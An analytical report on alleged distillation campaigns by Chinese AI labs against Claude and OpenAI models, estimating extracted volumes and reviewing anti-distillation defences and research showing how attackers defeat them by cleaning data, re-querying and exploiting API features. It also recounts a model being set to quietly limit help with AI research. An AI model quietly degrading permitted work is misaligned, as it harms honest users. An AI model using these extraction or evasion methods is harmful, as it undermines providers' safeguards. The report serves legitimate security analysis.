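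Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports far larger figures. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which it calls the largest such campaign it has measured. It attributes 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 3.4 million to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) in 17 days of June and July, and 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. The total is about 190 million, four-fifths of it from Alibaba. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company to collect such transcripts, but it gives no count for either.

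According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They saved this reasoning and used it to train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. At the campaign's peak, they collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

Like Alibaba, Xiaomi doesn't fit Kevin Xu's theory of a data shortage. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi took its customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude, which suggests that it wanted better answers to questions it already had.

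The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim about the value of distillation. In their September advisory, they call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. They also credit it with helping Chinese models narrow the performance gap, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies infer distillation's central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence of how badly the companies wanted the data but weaker evidence of how much it improved their models.

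The agencies also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model and GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2, and that MiniMax drew on several versions of Claude and Gemini for M2. By mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

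The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That can't be right as written, at least for R1, because R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 not until August. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the dates they give would still need correcting.

I would be cautious about treating the advisory as independent confirmation of the companies' figures.

 

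Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic heavily championed the investigation behind the agencies' findings. The agencies' total, billions of tokens across millions of requests, is also too imprecise to check the companies' counts. On 30 September, OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, as Ruberry reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

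Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Liu reported in February that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations. China's Ministry of Commerce, however, said the allegations lacked any legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength in science and technology". In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese examples.

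### From exchanges to tokens

Comparing a campaign with a training set requires converting exchanges into tokens. In his Interconnects essay on the February accusations, Nathan Lambert assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a combined total of roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns. CNAS applies his estimate to all three accused companies and claims that, even if the tokens were divided among them, each share would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the entire dataset DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

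The size of R1's set is also an estimate. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumes 8,000 tokens for each, which gives the 6.4 billion tokens that CNAS cites. Epoch AI's later essay, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), assumes about 5,000 tokens for each and gets 4 billion.

The table applies Lambert's rate to each of Anthropic's counts and compares the result with the 6.4 billion figure.

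| Company | Anthropic's report | Exchanges | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Multiple of R1's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 236–590 |
| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 36–90 |
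| DeepSeek | September | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 19–47 |
| Zhipu | September | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| Xiaomi | September | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 0.6–1.6 |

The February figures, the only ones from Anthropic that CNAS cites, are too small to support its claim. MiniMax's share is between 10 and 100 times as large as R1's set, Moonshot's is at most about 10 times as large, and DeepSeek's is smaller than the set. Even the combined total of 400 billion is only about 63 times as large. The September figures support the claim for Alibaba, whose share would be several hundred times as large as R1's set.

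DeepSeek's numbers changed the most. In February, Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, V4, and guessed that a small team was responsible. That was a reasonable view of 150,000 exchanges, but at the rate Anthropic reports for July, DeepSeek would have made that many about every four hours.

All the token figures depend on Lambert's rate, which he offered only as an assumption. Coding software often resends the whole conversation with each new request, so a simple count can include the same text many times. If an average exchange yielded only 1,000 tokens of new text, MiniMax's February campaign would come to 13 billion tokens, about twice R1's set, and Alibaba's to 151 billion, about 24 times R1's set. Lambert's rate may be too high for Alibaba, because it implies a total between a tenth and a quarter of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which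 DeepSeek pre-trained V3, an enormous amount for what Anthropic describes as fine-tuning data.

Many exchanges may not have produced a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the others would only have served customers. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces that it had already collected, so a single trace could pass through Claude more than once.

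The counts could also be too low. They leave out anything Anthropic failed to detect, campaigns against other American models, and transcripts that laboratories bought from resellers.

### What a given volume is worth

The amount of data a developer takes from a rival's model is a poor guide to its effect. In its study of R1, Epoch AI found it notable that a limited amount of fine-tuning on reasoning traces could turn a good base model into a competent reasoner. DeepSeek's February haul was therefore not obviously too small to matter, even if Lambert was right that it didn't matter much in practice.

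Lambert thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. His team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on a set of about 20 billion tokens, and he considers a set ten times as large very reasonable. But he warns that adding another model's outputs to a training pipeline is a research problem in itself. Researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse.

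Evidence from 2023 suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged these models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models than by imitating proprietary ones.

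Base models are far stronger now than in the 2023 study, and R1's fine-tuning set was some 40 times larger than the largest in that study, with much of it consisting of reasoning traces. Anthropic now claims nearly the opposite of the 2023 result. It says that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It also reports "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. But it gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how large the uplift was or how the distilled models compared with models trained on other data.

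The best public numbers are for several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. Epoch AI's 2026 essay compares the results. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
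| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students come close to R1, while the smallest scores less than half as high as R1 on AIME and GPQA. These scores don't show how much distillation added, because each Qwen model already had some ability before it learned from R1. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much more pre-training computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same scores. It finds that the model would need several times as much for GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude more for MATH.

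Because the two tests give such different results, Epoch AI is wary of relying on either and also looks for cases where a model kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of how Lambert's team built the model, so it accounts for at most that saving. In another case, human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

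Epoch AI calls this evidence "patchy" and tentatively concludes from it that distillation can let a developer get several times as much out of its computing. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation tripled what a rival could do with its computing, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold, and a fivefold gain would shrink it to twofold. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could close the whole gap. The calculation also assumes that the leader gets no comparable benefit from distilling its own models, although leading developers routinely distill theirs.

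Sources disagree about how the Qwen students were trained, which affects how well the R1 results apply to extraction. Epoch AI says in a note that the students learned from R1's full probabilities, which a customer of Claude can't obtain. But Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, written the day after R1's release, describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on data derived from R1. If that is right, the students learned from text, much as an extractor's model would. They still had one advantage, because DeepSeek could give them R1's complete reasoning, while American developers try to hide their models' reasoning.

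### Why benchmark scores can't settle it

The pattern of a model's strengths does not show whether it was trained by distillation. CNAS observed in June that Chinese models came closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this difference if coding ability is easier to extract than abstract reasoning. But as CNAS points out, the scores would look the same if a company with limited computing had put most of it into coding because customers pay for it.

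Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently from American ones, partly because they need good scores to attract attention, and that this makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI similarly worries that distilled models may do well on particular tests and less well elsewhere. A narrow gap on a popular benchmark could therefore reflect distillation, business priorities, preparation for the test, or a combination of these.

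Some analysts compare models' wording instead of their scores. They find the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then use the similarities to build a family tree of models. Epoch AI mentions such results suggesting that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. But its author isn't sure how much weight they deserve, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Even a reliable family tree would only show which model another had learned from, not how much it had gained.

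CNAS describes a direct way to measure the gain from distillation, which would be to train the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without, and compare the scores. But nobody outside the companies has the base model or the developer's private training data, and the distilled data is scattered across several American providers. CNAS expects a full-scale version to cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and cites a projection that such training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

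The experiment would be more useful for policy if it included a third training run, with the best substitute for Claude's data. A laboratory that lost access to Claude would buy data, generate some with its own model or distil from an open one. If a model scored 70 with Claude's data, 50 with nothing in its place and 65 with the best substitute, extraction would have contributed 20 points, but blocking it would lower the score by only 5. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of a strategy concerns something like the 20-point contribution, while the benefit of containment depends on the 5-point loss.

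CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments on open models, across different methods and sizes. These would give reference points, though CNAS doubts the results would carry over neatly to the largest models. A student model that starts ahead after fine-tuning might keep its lead through months of reinforcement learning, or the other model might catch up. The type of task matters too. Using an American model to grade 10,000-token solutions probably has quite a different effect from using it to grade 10-million-token ones.

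### The main reason, or one among several

Chinese documents show how common distillation is more clearly than how much it achieves. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 article in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Chinese companies have built software to automate it and employ specialist workers to prepare the training material.

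Some of the projects were small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, and further trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. An Alibaba paper from April 2025 reveals more about industrial practice. Alibaba's researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to write such plans.

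A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distilling American models is attractive because a model has to answer a difficult question only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes. The Chinese government encourages distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found no instruction in the official documents to distil American models.

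These papers establish that Chinese researchers openly trained on American outputs, which hardly anyone disputes. They mostly concern smaller models or particular skills, and the people who publish a method may not be the people running secret campaigns. CNAS cites two Chinese insiders. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has written that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. Their remarks suggest that Chinese companies depend on the practice, but don't show how much.

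People interviewed by Reuters disagreed about how much Chinese developers have gained from distilling American models. An American official familiar with US-Chinese talks in Chengdu in July said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious interest in promoting its own account.

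DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, offers some support for the second view. In its study of R1, Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation to train as V3 but performed significantly worse. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms, including a more efficient design in which only a small part of the model is used for each token. It adds that DeepSeek may also have had better data, though much less is known about this. That data could include distilled text.

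The two sides also seem to disagree about what V3 cost, but they count different things. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and estimated that V3's pre-training cost about $5.3 million. That estimate covers only computer time for the training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or data. DeepSeek could have reported its computing bill accurately while getting valuable training material for much less than American companies spent to make it possible.

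Improvements in AI efficiency tend to multiply, and part of the argument over the "main reason" for rivals' progress comes from treating them as if they added up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distillation triples what a laboratory gets from its computing, better algorithms triple it again, and better engineering doubles it. The laboratory then gets 18 times as much from the same computing. Without distillation it would get only six times as much, and would need three times the computing to reach the same result. It could therefore be fair both for an American official to call distillation decisive and for a Chinese engineer to say that the laboratory did most of the work itself.

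## Making a model's answers harder to learn from

A developer can try to limit how much a rival gains from extraction by making each answer less useful for training. This is difficult because a clear, correct solution to a programming problem shows how to solve it, which is what makes it useful both to a customer and for training a student model.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, uses two measures to describe this trade-off. If $S$ is a model's score on some test, then

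$$\text{DE} = \frac{S(\text{student trained on protected answers})}{S(\text{student trained on unprotected answers})}$$

$$\text{DC} = 1 - \frac{S(\text{teacher with the defence})}{S(\text{teacher without it})}$$

Distillation effectiveness (DE) is 1 when the defence makes no difference to the student, and falls as the defence gets stronger. Distillation cost (DC) is the share of the teacher's score that honest customers lose. A developer wants both to be low. Refusing every request would leave a student with nothing to learn from, but it would also raise DC to 1.

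### Withholding or altering the answer

The most common defence is to hide the reasoning trace. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead. Google also began hiding Gemini's traces, and Nathan Lambert, in his Interconnects essay on the February accusations, thinks the likely reason is fear of distillation.

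Other defences change the answer itself. A provider can paraphrase it with a second model, cut it off after a certain length, or poison the data by replacing some correct answers with plausible wrong ones. Jiang tested all of these, as well as removing the reasoning. The teacher model was Qwen3-14B, an open model standing in for a commercial one. It answered 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each altered set.

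The students then took tests of competition mathematics, Python programming and conversation. The table shows seven of the nine defences. The last column shows how much each defence hurts honest customers, averaged over the three tests.

| Defence | Student: mathematics | Student: programming | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Cost to customers (DC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
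| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% of answers poisoned | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 30% of answers poisoned | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that it had less effect in programming because code contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the finished program. Paraphrasing failed because a correct solution is still correct when reworded. It also hurt customers, since the paraphrasing model sometimes broke working code.

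Poisoning the answers hurt customers more than it hurt the student. With 30% of the answers wrong, the teacher's score in mathematics fell by almost a quarter, while the student's fell by 1.2 percentage points. A rival that checks answers before training could discard many of the wrong ones. Jiang's student was trained without this check.

Most of the small differences in the table are probably noise. The programming test has 164 problems, so the rise from 91.5% to 93.9% is only four more problems solved. On the 500 mathematics problems, chance alone would typically move a score by about two points.

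Jiang's measure also makes weak defences look weaker than they may be. The student was already a capable model before it was trained on the teacher's answers, and the results table omits its score at that point. Suppose it started at 65% in mathematics. Distillation would then have added 2.8 points, and a defence that held the student to 66% would have removed almost two-thirds of that gain, although DE would still be 0.97. A fairer measure would divide by the gain instead of the whole score.

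The result for removing reasoning has a different problem. The teacher answered each question as usual, and the defence then deleted everything except the final answer. The teacher's own score in mathematics fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang attributes this to the loss of the reasoning, but deleting the working shouldn't make an answer wrong. If the deletion often removed or garbled the answer too, the student trained on damaged data, and the result overstates both the protection and the drop in the teacher's accuracy.

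Commercial providers return an explained answer with a summary of the reasoning, rather than a bare "42", and OpenAI has tested what a student model loses when it gets only that. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes training two copies of one pretrained model on a teacher model's work. One copy learned from the exact reasoning traces, and the other from what a customer normally sees, which is the final responses, the summaries and the model's use of tools. The tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

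After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained only on summaries. After further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing that OpenAI tested for answering. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking ability. But the result suggests that hiding traces hinders a rival less than is commonly thought if the rival does its own reinforcement learning, as every serious competitor does.

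### The cost of doing it secretly

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Anthropic seems to have tried something similar. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code showed that the company's API silently added fake tool definitions to some sessions, presumably to give false data to anyone recording them.

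A provider that secretly alters answers risks losing the trust of customers who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would quietly limit the model's help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Critics objected that academic researchers would no longer know whether they were testing the real model. By the following evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic had dropped the secrecy and said it would openly switch the affected users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

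That plan concerned help with AI research. For suspected distillation, Anthropic had said all along that customers would be able to see its interventions. But the episode shows a risk in the agencies' advice. A provider is never certain who is distilling, so if it secretly gives suspects worse answers, any customer might be getting them.

### Choosing words that harm a student

In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed a more precise form of interference, antidistillation sampling (ADS). Among the words that the teacher rates as plausible at each point in its answer, ADS favours those that would do the most damage to a student trained on them.

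The developer can't see the rival's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. In mathematical terms, the method works roughly as follows. Let $\theta$ be the stand-in's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its error on the tasks that the developer wants to protect. Training on a word $v$ shifts the weights in the direction that makes $v$ more likely, which is $\nabla \log p_\theta(v)$. The resulting change in the error is approximately proportional to

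$$h(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(v)$$

If $h(v)$ is positive, learning that word makes the stand-in worse at those tasks. Calculating $h$ separately for every word in the vocabulary would take far too long, but a finite difference gives nearly the same number:

$$h(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\theta)}(v) - \log p_\theta(v)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number, and $\theta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\theta)$ describes a copy of the stand-in that the developer has deliberately made slightly worse. A word that is more probable in the worse copy than in the original is one that pushes a student in the same bad direction. The software then picks the next word with probability

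$$P(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log P_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{T} + \lambda\, h(v)\right)$$

$T$ is the temperature, as before, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. When $\lambda$ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary sampling.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method works and where it goes wrong. Suppose $T$ is 1 and the teacher, partway through a solution, has three candidates for the next word.

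| Next word | Harm score $h$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | −1 | 60% | 35% | 1% |
| "therefore" | +1 | 39% | 61% | 41% |
| an irrelevant word | +3 | 1% | 4% | 58% |

At the moderate setting, the teacher mostly writes "therefore" instead of "so", which is no worse for the customer. At the stronger setting, the harm score outweighs the teacher's own word probabilities, and the answer is usually nonsense. According to Libon and colleagues' summary of the original tests, ADS lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%.

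Defensive output generation (DOGe), by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the teacher before anyone uses it, so that its ordinary output is harder to learn from. In trace rewriting, by Ma and colleagues, the teacher reasons normally, and the provider then rewrites the reasoning trace before releasing it.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared all three defenses under matched conditions. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, the student had 7 billion, and each extraction method could send 1,000 prompts. ADS reduced the gains of a method that generates its own follow-up questions, but had little effect on plain imitation of the teacher's answers or on the method of Chen and colleagues, which trains a student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. DOGe's results also varied by extraction method. Trace rewriting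 reduced the student's performance more consistently, but only modestly.

A developer doesn't know which training method a rival will use, so it can't count on the most favourable of these results. The mixed findings for ADS are a particular problem because plain imitation is the simplest method a rival could try.

### Students that clean their data and ask again

Most tests of these defences assume that a rival asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. In practice, a rival can filter or correct the answers before training on them. The provider can't limit this once the answers are on the rival's computers, and the rival can try a new cleaning method on stored answers months later.

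Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies three things about the attacker. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of requests the attacker can send. The data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts it has. The interface profile describes what the API lets customers send and what it returns. Earlier evaluations usually set $Q$ equal to $D$, but a real attacker can repeat prompts. Repeating one costs only the price of another answer, whereas good new prompts are expensive to write.

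The group retested ADS using the original models and 5,231 school mathematics problems. They considered only settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, assuming that customers wouldn't accept less. In the original evaluation, training on the answers produced at the strongest of these settings had left the student worse than not training on them. Deleting obviously damaged passages from the collected answers recovered much of the student's lost accuracy with no extra requests, and training on the cleaned answers helped at every setting.

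At the three mildest settings, a developer that could send twice as many requests as it had prompts recovered most of the remaining lost accuracy, bringing its student close to its accuracy without ADS. The developer used the extra requests on problems the teacher had got wrong the first time.

The stronger settings did better against a fixed budget, but there the researchers point out an inconsistency. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate also forces honest customers to ask again. If the teacher solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, a customer needs $1/p_i$ attempts on average, and the mean over $n$ problems is

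$$\frac{Q}{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If the teacher solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, its overall accuracy is 70%, and a customer needs an average of about 1.6 attempts per problem. The researchers argue that because the damage from ADS makes customers retry, an attacker should be allowed at least as many attempts. When they allowed this, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

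They then changed one detail of what the API accepted from customers, a feature that some providers offer and Anthropic has removed from its recent models. This raised the student's accuracy by about another five percentage points. With a large enough query budget, the student recovered almost fully at every setting, so the defence's effect on the same teacher and student fell from a 40% reduction to almost none.

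The experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because school mathematics problems have known answers and the attacker can easily tell which problems to ask again. A rival collecting legal analysis or business advice couldn't sort good answers from bad as easily. The models were also small, and the researchers didn't test ADS behind an API that summarises its reasoning traces, as commercial APIs do. But they weren't looking for the best attack, and the simple steps they took were enough to reverse the conclusion.

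Defences in other fields have also looked good until someone designed an attack with them in mind. The ETH group cites changes to images meant to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style, and defences against jailbreaks. They worry that a company or government could rely on a defence that has only been tested against passive students, and neglect better ones. Allouah and colleagues independently reached a similar result with a student that gives more weight to the collected traces it can learn the most from.

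### Marks that identify a copy

If a provider can't stop a student from learning, it might at least prove afterwards that it did. A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a model's word choices. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the software slightly favours one of them. A reader notices nothing. But someone with the key can count the favoured words in a text and test whether there are too many. If $g$ of the $n$ words come from the favoured half, then

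$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

In unmarked text, $z$ is usually between −2 and 2. A text of 1,000 words with 560 from the favoured half has a $z$ of about 3.8, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts.

A student model trained on marked text may also favour the same words, though less strongly. If only 51% of its words come from the favoured half, the provider would need about 36,000 words to be equally certain, but it can ask the suspect model for as much text as it likes. Unlike poisoning, watermarking does little or no harm to honest customers, and Jiang recommends this approach after finding that the other defences fail.

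However, Liu and colleagues got discouraging results when they benchmarked three marking schemes by training students on marked and unmarked versions of the same answers. As intended, none of the schemes changed the students' abilities much, but the marks often didn't carry over to the students. Antidistillation fingerprinting frequently left no detectable signal in the student. Radioactivity sometimes gave a weaker signal in the student trained on marked text than in the one trained on unmarked text. GINSEW worked clearly only when the student's developer generated its own follow-up questions.

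The researchers also rewrote marked answers automatically before training on them, to see whether a rival could remove the evidence. For fingerprinting and GINSEW, training on the original marked answers had left no reliable signal to remove. For Radioactivity, both rewriting methods weakened the signal but also lowered the student's average accuracy, from 58.1% to 56.1% with the gentler method and to 48.6% with the harsher one. The student's answers also resembled the teacher's much less. A watermark would be useful if removing it forced a rival to damage its own training data, even if the watermark never proved copying.

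These results come from only 1,000 prompts. An extraction campaign with millions of exchanges would give a student model far more chances to learn a pattern, so the marks might survive better, but nobody has shown this publicly.

Another approach, lineage verification, doesn't change the answers. The provider gives the suspect model a set of diagnostic questions and checks whether its answers match the teacher's suspiciously often. Liu and colleagues tested one such tool, DuFFin, which didn't consistently rank copied models above unrelated ones. An unreliable test could expose an innocent developer to sanctions.

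Even a perfect watermark would not give a prosecutor enough evidence that a developer had used false accounts to get Claude's answers. Customers post those answers on public websites, and developers scrape the sites for training data, so a mark in the student would show only that it had trained on Claude's text. A provider could connect a student to particular accounts by marking each account's answers with a different key, but it would still have to find out who was behind those accounts.

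### What Anthropic changed in October

The companies' own reports are far more optimistic than the academic ones. Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 that new safeguards had reduced the data taken in distillation campaigns by about 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company also says the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". These appear to be the same measurement, since tenfold and hundredfold reductions are cuts of 90% and 99%.

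KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes Anthropic's changes, including rules that control where hidden reasoning can go. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened since 31 August can't edit certain parts of an earlier conversation. Older models, which have weaker protections, can't read reasoning traces produced by newer ones. Only the organisation whose request produced a Claude Sonnet 5.5 trace can access it.

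Anthropic also trained a two-stage classifier, a pair of models that screen requests for attempts to obtain the full reasoning. Internal and external teams attacked it, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic penalises repeated attempts by banning accounts, capping their usage and charging for blocked requests. The company says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

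These safeguards partly avoid the trade-off that defeated the academic defences. Paraphrasing and ADS make answers worse for everyone. Anthropic can block requests for a model's hidden reasoning without making its answers worse, because customers don't receive that reasoning anyway. Few honest customers have a reason to ask for it, so these requests are easier to recognise than distillation in general. But ordinary answers and summaries remain available, and a student model can learn a great deal from them, especially about programming.

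OpenAI reports a similar improvement. On 30 September, it said it had strengthened the protection of hidden reasoning across users, organisations and families of models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. In November it published tests of newer safeguards, in which automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

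If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 500 of them for each success at a rate of 0.2%, compared with fewer than two before. OpenAI's attackers also adapted to the system's responses, unlike the students in most academic tests. But OpenAI chose the attackers and ran the test itself. Its figures measure how often attacks succeed in a test, whereas Anthropic's measure how much reasoning distillers actually took.

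Anthropic's figure is in some ways more useful because it concerns real campaigns, but it can only include extraction that Anthropic detected. Detected extraction would also fall tenfold if real extraction only halved while the share that Anthropic detects fell from 50% to 10%. There is no evidence that this happened, though operators who face stronger filters have a reason to hide better. The figure also leaves out anything the same companies took from other providers. KultureGeek notes that nobody has independently audited the figure, and that Anthropic says it hasn't yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. The company doesn't know how long its defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

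The range of 90 to 99% is also wider than it looks, because a 90% cut leaves ten times as much as a 99% cut. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, by Anthropic's count. A 90% cut would leave about 300,000 a day, enough for a company to match the roughly 800,000 examples in R1's fine-tuning set in less than three days. A 99% cut would leave about 30,000 a day, and collecting the same number would take just under four weeks.

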